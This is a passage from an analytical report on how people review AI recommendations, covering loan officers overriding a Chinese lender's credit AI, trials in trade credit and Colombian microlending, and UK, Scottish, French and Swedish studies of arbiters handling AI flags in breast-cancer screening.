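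Fatigue is also difficult to separate from hurry. Officers approve the most loans during the peak hours of 10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m. They start at 8 a.m., and many stay on after a free dinner at 5 p.m. Officers who approve a loan at 4:45 p.m. may be tired, or they may be rushing to finish their work. The loss at peak hours was the smallest of the seven losses.

Together, the twelve features, the month, the industry and the individual officer explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution. The features can help a lender design the job, but they're nearly useless for predicting whether an officer is right about a particular loan.

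### When loan quality entered the evaluation

Until July 2024 the company paid officers a fixed salary and a bonus, with no explicit measure of loan quality. The new evaluation gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months.

Under the new rules, comments about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains, and the losses from shared origins and remote customer officers shrank and were no longer statistically significant. An officer who will be marked down for a default has less reason to favour a borrower from the same place.

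Other losses grew. The loss from being behind on approvals was larger than before, perhaps because the number of loans still made up half of the evaluation. Officers also did worse with borrowers who had other loans, and the loss at peak hours appeared only in the second half of the year. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended more on loan quality, and that the decisions tired them more. The first change fits the earlier arithmetic about blame if officers expected to answer personally for a default whether or not they had followed the AI, because they would then trust their own reading more.

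This is a before-and-after comparison, and at about the same time the company also separated the loan officers' department from the one that looks for new customers. The two had shared an executive until then, and separating them could by itself have reduced the pressure to approve weak applications. Chen and colleagues also left out loans with money still outstanding, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year. They don't report whether the officers' average contribution rose after July, so the new evaluation may have improved some decisions and worsened others without any overall gain.

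### How much of the gain comes from lending more

The company didn't issue the loans on the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues scale each loan to estimate what it would have earned under those terms. If the AI recommended half the officer's amount, they assume the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it in the same pattern, with interest at the AI's rate.

Suppose the AI recommends CNY 100,000, the officer approves CNY 200,000 at the same rate, and the borrower uses all of it and repays. If the loan earns 8%, the officer's decision earns CNY 16,000, and the method credits the AI with CNY 8,000. It counts the CNY 8,000 difference as the officer's contribution, though the officer only doubled the loan. In a quarter of the sampled loans, the officer approved at least five times what the AI had suggested.

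Chen and colleagues find that loan size, with the usual controls, explains about 37% of the variation in the officers' contribution. Adding the interest rate, the term and whether the officer overrode a refusal raises this only to 42%. With all of these included, overriding a refusal makes no detectable difference to the officers' contribution.

The average gain is weak evidence that officers can tell good borrowers from bad ones, because a uniform increase in loan size might have produced a larger gain. The officers approved 27% more credit than the AI recommended. If the lender had kept the AI's interest rates and raised every recommended amount by 27%, the same method would put the average profit at about CNY 15,400, compared with the officers' CNY 13,153. This doesn't prove that the lender should raise every loan, because larger loans may lead to more defaults and some borrowers would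 have gone elsewhere rather than pay the AI's higher rates.

The extra lending also costs money. Chen and colleagues discount repayments at the rate Chinese banks charge each other, and a small lending company probably pays more to borrow. If it pays three percentage points more and the additional CNY 34,899 per loan is outstanding for a year, the extra cost is CNY 1,047, which eliminates the gain.

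In a discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper, Liu calls equal default its most troubling assumption. An officer does the most harm by granting a loan so large that the borrower can't repay it. The method assumes that this borrower would have defaulted on the AI's smaller loan too, so it doesn't credit the AI's recommendation with avoiding the default. About 16% of the sampled borrowers were at some point more than ten days late, which the company counts as a default. Chen and colleagues get similar results without these borrowers, but leaving them out also removes every case in which the officer's larger loan caused the default.

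Chen and colleagues make even stranger assumptions about refusals. If the AI recommended refusing an applicant, they assume that the company would have lent the AI's suggested amount to someone else at the previous month's average rate, and that this person would have repaid just as the actual borrower did. For 61% of the loans, therefore, the AI's estimated profit comes from a hypothetical borrower.

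The sample also contains no refused applicants, because Chinese privacy rules forbid the company to keep their data. Chen and colleagues say officers rarely refuse someone the AI has approved. Liu sensibly suggests reporting how many such refusals there were. If they make up less than 5% of applications, the problem is small, but at 20–30% the findings would need much stronger caveats. He expects the missing cases to exaggerate the value of soft information, since officers who heard something discouraging would have refused the applicant, who would then not appear in the data. The findings may also understate the damage from favouritism and targets.

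Profit also doesn't measure what happens to borrowers. The company recovers nearly all its principal, partly because it visits late payers, sometimes shames them in front of relatives and business associates, and sues them if that fails. A larger loan can therefore be profitable even if repaying it ruins the borrower's family.

### A slider that left total lending unchanged

A randomised trial in trade credit, where a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later, avoids much of this problem. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 suppliers that used a company called Credit2B to assess their customers. Credit2B's neural network gave each customer a score from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit.

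At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider that started at the recommended limit. Staff could move it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive" to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other half still saw a fixed recommendation. Neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

Staff without the slider could often depart from the recommendation, but many needed approval from senior management or were allowed only small deviations. Most suppliers required a Credit2B report in the file for each credit decision. Moving the slider changed the limit in that report, so the paperwork matched the decision. The trial therefore tested the effect of making overrides easier, which is probably the more useful question for an organisation whose staff already have formal authority.

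Suppliers with the slider increased their deviations from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases. Their total lending didn't change detectably, so any improvement had to come from choosing better among customers.

Over the next two months, suppliers with the slider saw a 13% larger reduction in late payments, and fewer of their debts were likely to go to a collection agency. The gains came from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had the least information. The slider made no detectable difference to payments by public companies or by private ones with an account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn.

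The slider made payments worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Suppliers with the slider also had a much larger increase in orders, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. A reviewer whose goal differs from the one the model was designed for will make overrides that look like errors on the model's measure, and the organisation has to decide whether it wants reviewers to pursue that goal.

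Two months is a short time for judging credit, and Costello and colleagues did not preregister which groups of customers they would compare, though they had theoretical reasons for the choice. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board. Even so, their study used random assignment, which makes it better evidence than the Zhejiang study for the claim that staff have information about some customers that a model lacks.

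### Committees that expected a score

*The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) found that staff at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, thought harder when they received a score, rather than ceasing to think, as an organisation might fear. Each branch had a committee made up of the loan officer who had visited the applicant, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The committee could approve or reject an application, send the officer to collect more information, or refer the application to a regional manager.

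The trial covered 1,421 applications at eight branches. When the committee began to discuss an application, it learned which of three groups the application was in:

- In the control group, the committee decided without a credit score.
- In the second group, it saw the score at the start.
- In the third group, it made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change its mind.

When committees had a score, the share of applications on which they reached a decision rose by 4.6 percentage points from 89%, and referrals to the regional manager fell by about half. Committees also spent about 46 seconds (16%) longer per application than the usual 4.7 minutes, with most of the extra time going to applications that already took longest. Average loan size and default rates didn't change detectably.

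In the third group, the share of applications that committees decided was 3.9 percentage points higher than in the control group before they saw the score, and 5.2 points higher afterwards. About three quarters of the increase therefore came when they knew a score was coming but had no new information. Paravisini and Schoar's explanation is that the loan officer knows the applicant best and can get away with a vague account as long as colleagues can't check it, but the coming score makes a careless judgement easier to spot.

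The three-quarters figure is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the 3.9 points runs from about 0.2 to 7.6. The score also gave only a risk of default, not a recommendation to approve or refuse, so the trial doesn't show how committees would respond to a recommendation they thought was wrong. But it gives some support to Pesapane's advice that radiologists should form their own reading before they open the AI's. People may judge more carefully if they have to commit to a view first and know that a comparison will follow.

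In Zhejiang the officer receives the AI's report before the meeting. The company could instead first show the officer the applicant's accounts and any striking figures, which would prompt useful questions. It could then withhold the recommendation until the officer had recorded a provisional decision. None of these studies tested that order with an interview, but it would be easy to try.

### When the interview pays for itself

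Letting loan officers override recommendations costs money even when they don't do it, because they still have to review each application. Suppose, using invented figures, that an officer costs the Zhejiang company CNY 150 an hour, spends an hour on each application including the report, and approves half of them. Review then costs CNY 300 per approved loan. If officers really add CNY 1,044 per loan, that is more than three times the cost of review. But if three quarters of that amount comes simply from lending more, their judgement adds only CNY 261, which is less than the review costs.

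Human review is most worth paying for when the reviewer can get information that isn't available to the model. In the trade credit trial, this was true of obscure private firms. At a small-business lender, it is probably also true of applicants with an odd figure in their accounts that a phone call could explain. If an applicant has a long, ordinary record and the model's inputs include all of it, half an hour of an officer's time is hard to justify on profit alone, though the law or fairness to the applicant may still require it.

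Officers need less freedom with borrowers who have several other loans. The company already tags these borrowers, so it could let officers approve them but require a second opinion before lending more than the AI recommends. Officers who know something important could still override the AI, and the requirement would limit losses from those who misread a complicated set of debts.

The company could address several of the other losses without taking away the officers' authority. It could stop assigning applicants to officers from the same province and take down the screen that shows which officers are behind. It could also count all of an officer's decisions instead of only approvals. An officer who is behind at four o'clock would then have no reason to approve a doubtful loan rather than refuse it.

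The company could measure how much its officers add to profit by applying the AI's recommendations unchanged to a random share of applications. If profits vary between loans about as much as they did in 2024, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 loans in each group should be enough to detect a difference of CNY 1,044 fairly reliably. The company approves that many in two to four weeks, but borrowers would take a year or more to repay. A third group, with the AI's amounts raised by 27% and no interview, would show whether officers do better than a uniform increase.

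## Arbitration and staffing when AI replaces one breast-screening reader

The loan officers in Zhejiang decide alone whether an AI's recommendation is wrong, but UK breast screening already has a procedure for disagreements between two readers. In the most commonly studied plan for AI, the software replaces one reader, and arbiters still decide when it disagrees with the other. These arbiters have most of what a reviewer needs, including long experience, the woman's earlier mammograms and the final say on whether to recall her. However, they are in short supply, and an AI that flags more women than the reader it replaces gives them more work.

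### Who may read and who may arbitrate

The NHS invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. England's guidance for image reading, *Breast screening*, requires double reading. Each reader must report at least 5,000 cases a year, including at least 4,000 screening cases and 1,500 first reads. The second reader may know the first reader's opinion, unless the service chooses blind reading. A second reader raises the number of cancers found by about 10%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, but also raises the number of recalls if nobody arbitrates.

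Mammogram readers don't have to be doctors. They include radiologists, breast clinicians and two grades of specially trained radiographer. Under the *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, all of them train at a nationally approved centre. Consultant radiographers then work autonomously, while advanced practitioners work under supervision. Two advanced practitioners may read the same mammogram, but if they disagree, they cannot settle the case themselves, and a single arbiter must be at consultant level. Only doctors could be single arbiters until 2016, when the programme admitted consultant radiographers, as the Society of Radiographers reported at the time.

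A service can also convene a panel, which may include less experienced readers if an experienced one leads it. Single arbiters and panel leaders should have at least two years in breast screening and take part in assessment clinics, where recalled women have further tests. There they learn which of their suspicions turn out to be cancer. The service's director approves each arbiter and reviews their results every year. These requirements are far more specific than the "necessary competence" in the EU's AI Act.

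Most screening services choose one of two rules for sending cases to arbitration. Some send only the cases on which the two readers disagree, and a woman whom both readers want to recall goes straight to assessment. Others send every case in which at least one reader wants to recall the woman.

The choice of rule affects how much extra work an AI creates. Suppose each of two readers flags 50 women in 1,000, and they agree on 30 of them. Arbiters see 40 women under the first rule and 70 under the second. Now an AI replaces the second reader and flags 80 women, including the same 30. Arbiters see 70 women under the first rule, an increase of 75%, and 100 under the second, an increase of 43%. (The figures are invented.)

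Under both rules, arbiters review only women whom at least one reader has flagged. They can prevent needless recalls, but they can't find a cancer that both readers missed, and they can dismiss one that a reader found.

### Two London centres with different rules

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had real readers arbitrate, whereas many studies of AI in screening have simulated the arbiters' decisions. They used mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres. Most of the mammograms were from 2016, so the researchers knew which women were diagnosed with cancer within the next 39 months. They compared the two original readers with the first reader plus an AI made by Google.

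When a centre's own rule called for arbitration, two of the 22 participating readers decided the case together. They looked at the current mammogram and any earlier ones, then at the original readers' notes. In the AI cases, they saw the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The pairs made 8,732 arbitration decisions, none of which affected a patient.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
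|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations at centre 1 (disagreements only) | 891 | 2,158 (+142%) |
| Arbitrations at centre 2 (all recalls) | 2,558 | 3,125 (+22%) |
| Women with cancer recalled (sensitivity) | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer not recalled (specificity) | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The rule accounts for only part of the difference between the centres. Readers at centre 2 flagged women more freely, presumably because they knew arbiters would check every recall. The AI flagged women at a similar rate in both centres, so its rate differed more from the human readers' rate at centre 1, where readers were more cautious about recalling women.

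Sensitivity looks low because it counts cancers found years later, including many that no reader had seen in 2016. The AI combination was *non-inferior*, meaning that Warren and colleagues could rule out that it was more than five percentage points worse. That margin is generous for specificity, since five points would mean about 2,200 extra needless recalls in this sample, but specificity was in fact slightly better than with two human readers.

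Google employs many of the study's authors. The company also trained the participating readers and set the AI's threshold using earlier cases from each centre, as it would for a real customer. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research paid for the study.

### The 93 overruled cancers

Arbitration removed most of the AI's apparent advantage in finding cancers early. In 371 women, cancer surfaced later, either between two screenings (*interval cancers*) or at the next screening. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged about 33% of these women, compared with 14% for the two human readers. After arbitration, the shares were 8% and 6%. Over the whole sample, the AI combination recalled 356 women with cancer and the human readers 347, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

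Arbiters had overruled the AI's flag for 93 women who did have cancer. Warren and colleagues compared the AI's boxes with the cancers' true locations, which other specialists had marked.

| Where the AI had drawn its boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer and nowhere else | 24 |
| On the cancer and also elsewhere | 20 |
| On one cancer, but not on another in the same woman | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |
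| Unknown, because nobody had marked the cancer's location | 9 |

In 36 cases, the arbiters rejected a box that was in the wrong place, and it would be harsh to call this a mistake even though the woman had cancer. The 24 women in the first row are the strongest evidence that arbiters rejected good advice. For the 20 in the second row, the extra boxes may have made a correct one less convincing. The overruled cases averaged 1.27 wrong boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

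Earlier mammograms probably contributed as well. About three quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all the women in the AI arbitrations. An area that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless, and the AI doesn't look at old images, so an arbiter has good reason to give them more weight than the box the AI drew, although this reasoning fails when a cancer grows slowly. The old images don't explain everything, though. Where they were available, arbiters said the images affected the decision only slightly more often in the overruled cases (roughly two thirds) than in all AI arbitrations (60%).

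Arbiters' distrust of the AI is harder to measure. They were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 cases and in 48% of its arbitrations overall, but people who overrule an assessment will naturally say they are dissatisfied with it. Arbiters also dismissed more than half of the early cancers that the original human readers had flagged, so arbitration misses many such cancers even without an AI.

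Most of the 93 cancers would have been hard for anyone to confirm at the time. The original screening had found only 13 of them. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening, about three years later. If the arbiters had recalled all the women with these cancers, further tests might have found nothing in some of them. The arbiters' decisions would therefore probably have delayed the diagnosis of well under 93 cancers.

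The arbiters also rightly decided not to recall 2,307 women without cancer whom the AI had flagged, about 25 for each cancer case in which they overruled it. If the service had recalled all 2,400 women for whom the arbiters overruled the AI, at most 4% of them would have had cancer, compared with 20% of the women whom the arbiters and readers did recall in the AI arm. Telling arbiters to defer to the AI would therefore be a poor remedy.

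Better information might help arbiters keep more of the AI's correct flags. The AI calculates a score for each box, but the arbiters saw only the boxes. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the AI's confidence and the type of abnormality, and having the AI use earlier mammograms. They also suggest telling readers how their cases turned out. The participants had already watched a ten-minute video and studied 100 cases with the AI's output and the correct answer. That is more practice with a system's errors than most reviewers in this report received.

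### How much reading time the AI saves

Warren and colleagues report that the AI would cut reading time by 40%, assuming that one arbitration takes as much staff time as five ordinary reads. The reduction calculated from their counts is smaller if the total includes all the arbitration.

1. The AI removes 45,602 reads and adds 1,834 arbitrations, which are worth 9,170 reads. The net saving is 36,432 reads.
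2. Dividing this by the 91,204 original screening reads gives 40%. But those 91,204 reads leave out the 3,449 arbitrations that the human readers needed anyway.
3. Including those arbitrations raises the original workload to 108,449 reads, and the saving falls to 34%.
4. The AI couldn't process the mammograms of another 4,354 women, who would still need two human readers. Including their reads lowers the saving to 31%.

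The method also exaggerates the difference between the centres. Warren and colleagues report savings of 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. With the original arbitrations included, as in step 3, the savings are 33% and 34%.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) use the fuller calculation in a companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They tested the same AI on mammograms from five screening services. Google led this study too.

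| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening reads | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46% |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60% |
| Total, with one arbitration counted as five reads | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32% |

The remaining reads include two for each of the roughly 9,000 women whose mammograms the AI couldn't process.

The figure of five reads comes from a British study published in 2005, in which an arbitration took an average of 132 seconds and a radiologist's single read 25 seconds. Times may be quite different now, and a panel of three uses three people's time. The saving depends on the ratio as follows:

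| Staff time per arbitration | Change in total reader time |
|---|---|
| 2 reads | −40% |
| 5 reads | −32% |
| 10 reads | −21% |
| 25 reads | about 0% |

The AI saves 115,973 reads and adds 4,668 arbitrations. An arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as a read to cancel the saving, which is hard to imagine in any service. The AI would therefore almost certainly save time overall, but not necessarily the arbiters' time.

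Kelly and colleagues also estimated that the AI would raise the number of cancers found by about 18% to 20%. This estimate didn't account for arbitration, because they had no arbiters' decisions on the AI's flags. In Warren and colleagues' study, most of the advantage disappeared after arbiters reviewed such flags. An organisation that judges an AI only by what it flags will expect benefits that may be lost when people review those flags.

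### Why the extra work falls on senior staff

An advanced practitioner can do a first or second read but can't arbitrate alone. When AI takes over second reads, it removes work many people can do and adds arbitration, which only a few can do. Kelly and colleagues mention that some services let radiographers read but not arbitrate, so the effect on staffing varies from place to place.

Based on the times from the 2005 study, the AI saves about 805 hours of reading and adds about 171 hours of arbitration. If senior staff do all the arbitration, they save time overall only if they had been doing more than about 21% of the reads that the AI takes over. In a service where senior staff did 40% of those reads, they would save 322 hours of reading and spend 171 on additional arbitration. Where they did 10%, they would save 81 hours of reading but work 90 hours more overall, while their junior colleagues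 would have 725 fewer hours of work.

A service can avoid this by giving junior staff more of the remaining first reads, which frees senior staff to arbitrate. But senior staff need 1,500 first reads a year to stay qualified as arbiters. The UK already has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and Warren and colleagues cite a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028, so many services have little room to reassign reads.

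A service that responds to the AI by training fewer readers could run short of arbiters ten years later. Junior readers later become arbiters, and *Breast screening* says that arbitration skill comes with experience and feedback from assessment clinics. If every reader must report 4,000 screening cases a year, 249,916 reads can keep at most 62 people qualified and 133,943 can keep at most 33, not counting arbitrations. None of these studies followed a service long enough to show whether a shortage of arbiters develops.

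NHS rules require two human readers, so they would have to change before an AI could replace one. Readers are also asked to enter a reason for each recall in the national screening software. The AI doesn't supply one, so an arbiter can't read why it recalled a woman, as they could with a colleague's decision.

### Resetting the threshold

The number of cases that reach the arbiters also depends on the AI's *threshold*, the score above which it flags a mammogram. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI alongside normal screening at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024. It processed new mammograms as they arrived, but readers didn't see its output and it didn't affect anyone's care.

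The researchers had set the threshold using mammograms from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, they found the AI was flagging two to three times as many women as the first human reader, and raised the threshold.

| Share of women flagged | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First human reader, before the change | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, before the change | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, after the change | 4.7% | 4.7% |
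| AI, after the change | 6.7% | 10.0% |

The target was for the AI's flag rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 narrowly met this target, but service 2 missed it by more than three points. One likely reason for the high rates is a newer model of mammography machine. In the older data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on that model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016.

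If the AI had been a real second reader, the wrong threshold would have created more work for the arbiters. At service 1, it flagged 75 more women per 1,000 than the first reader did, and under either rule most of those women would have gone to arbitration. Arbiters who have to dismiss many false alarms may also become quicker to dismiss a correct flag.

The researchers could act within two weeks because they had the authority to change the threshold and they monitored the share of women flagged, which is known at once, while cancer outcomes take years. In a Scottish evaluation the same year, the vendor recommended recalibrating its AI before the start, but the screening service had neither the time nor the approvals to do so. The AI then flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. In normal use, Warren and colleagues expect each centre's staff to agree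 to the threshold. Arbiters see the false alarms first, so a centre would do well to include them in that decision.

### When readers know that an AI read first

Arbiters in the London study always knew which opinion came from the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing this matters. Four French radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes drawn by a first reader, either an AI or one of five other radiologists, and could accept, dismiss or add to the boxes. For a random half of the cases, they were told whether the first reader was human.

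Second readers corrected 13.6% of the first reader's errors when they didn't know who had made them, and 19.1% when they did. In their abstract, Sossavi and colleagues attribute the increase to disclosing that the first reader was an AI, but the comparison in their results also includes cases where the first reader was disclosed to be a colleague. The comparison therefore supports telling second readers where an opinion comes from, but doesn't establish that learning it came from an AI made them more critical.

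A separate analysis gives better evidence that radiologists treated the AI differently. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But in 13 cases the second reader dismissed a cancer that the first reader had correctly marked, and the first reader was the AI in all of them. Radiologists seem to have been more sceptical of the AI than of each other, whether or not it was right.

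This result looks different from those of experiments in which experienced readers missed cancers that an AI had failed to mark. The French radiologists had read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures, which may have made them warier of its errors. In addition, most of the AI's errors here were false alarms, which may be easier to resist than false all-clears.

Their scepticism didn't fully offset the AI's extra false alarms. Final decisions were correct in 80.8% of cases when the AI read first and in 85.0% when a radiologist did. The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening, so the percentages themselves won't apply to a screening service. One of the study's authors works for Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI.

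### Using the AI as an extra reader

The Scottish evaluation, called GEMINI, used an AI to look for cancers that double reading had missed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women screened in the Grampian region in 2023. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's results. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the AI's marks visible.

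They reviewed 1,345 mammograms in this way, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. Routine screening had found 106, so the AI and the extra review added about 10%. Arbiters had already decided not to recall four of the 11 women during ordinary arbitration. One in five of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, about the same as in the centre's routine screening.

The reviewers dismissed 96% of the AI's flags, usually within a minute. They dismissed more than half of these because nothing had changed since an earlier mammogram. The recorded times add up to at most about 18 hours. With three reviewers, that is at most about 54 hours of senior staff time, or roughly five hours for each additional cancer detected. Many services would probably consider that worthwhile if they had enough senior staff.

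The studies don't show whether the Scottish reviewers were better than the London arbiters at recognising the AI's correct flags. De Vries and colleagues don't yet know which of the 1,290 women whom the reviewers didn't recall will develop cancer, so some of the flags the reviewers dismissed may turn out to have been right, as in London. The instructions also differed. GEMINI's reviewers were told to recall women even for subtle changes that might point to cancer. A service that wants arbiters to take an AI's less certain flags seriously can give the same instruction, though it should expect more needless recalls.

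De Vries and colleagues also simulated a plan that would save time. The AI would replace the second reader only when it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy, and the extra review would continue as before. The number of human reads would fall by 31% if one person did each extra review, 25% if two did and 19% if three did. Employees of the AI's developer, Kheiron, and of DeepHealth are among the study's authors, but they had no access to the workspace where the others did the analysis.

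### Two Swedish trials

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 55,581 women published in 2023, tested Lunit's commercial AI as a second reader in live screening. The AI and two radiologists each read every mammogram, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women. Flagged cases went to the usual consensus meeting. One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. This pairing needed half as many radiologist reads before the meeting but sent 38% more cases to it, according to Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues. They cite a later analysis of the trial which found that the meetings gave less weight to the AI's flags than to a radiologist's, so the London arbiters' behaviour isn't just a product of an artificial study.

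Some routine screening now uses AI. De Vries and colleagues cite figures from Denmark's Capital Region, where AI-assisted reading reduced the reading workload by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, while finding about one more cancer per 1,000 women.

The largest trial, MASAI, used AI for triage and support instead of giving it a reader's vote. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describe how it worked. ScreenPoint Medical's software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10:

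- For scores of 1 to 7, one radiologist read the mammogram without the AI's marks.
- For scores of 8 and 9, one radiologist read it with the marks.
- For a score of 10, two radiologists read it with the marks.

If about a tenth of mammograms get a score of 10, then 1,000 women need 1,100 reads instead of 2,000, which is 45% fewer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a similar reduction of 44%, and also reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group.

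The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). With almost 53,000 women in each group, that is about 82 women compared with 93. The trial established that AI-supported screening was non-inferior on this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups (epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*).

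MASAI is strong evidence for the way it used AI, but it is not evidence that AI can safely replace a second reader whose disagreements go to arbitration, because its AI had no vote that arbiters could overrule. Sossavi, Roy and Molière pooled 13 studies and found that triage reduced recalls by 11% on average. When the AI acted as an independent reader, the effect on recalls varied widely, and they warn that this arrangement may simply move work to arbitration.

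Under triage, only one radiologist reads a low-risk mammogram, so no second reader can catch what that radiologist misses. A low score could easily make the radiologist search less carefully. If this had happened often in MASAI, the AI group should have had more interval cancers than the control group, but it had slightly fewer. However, the trial followed women for two years, and British women wait three years for their next mammogram.
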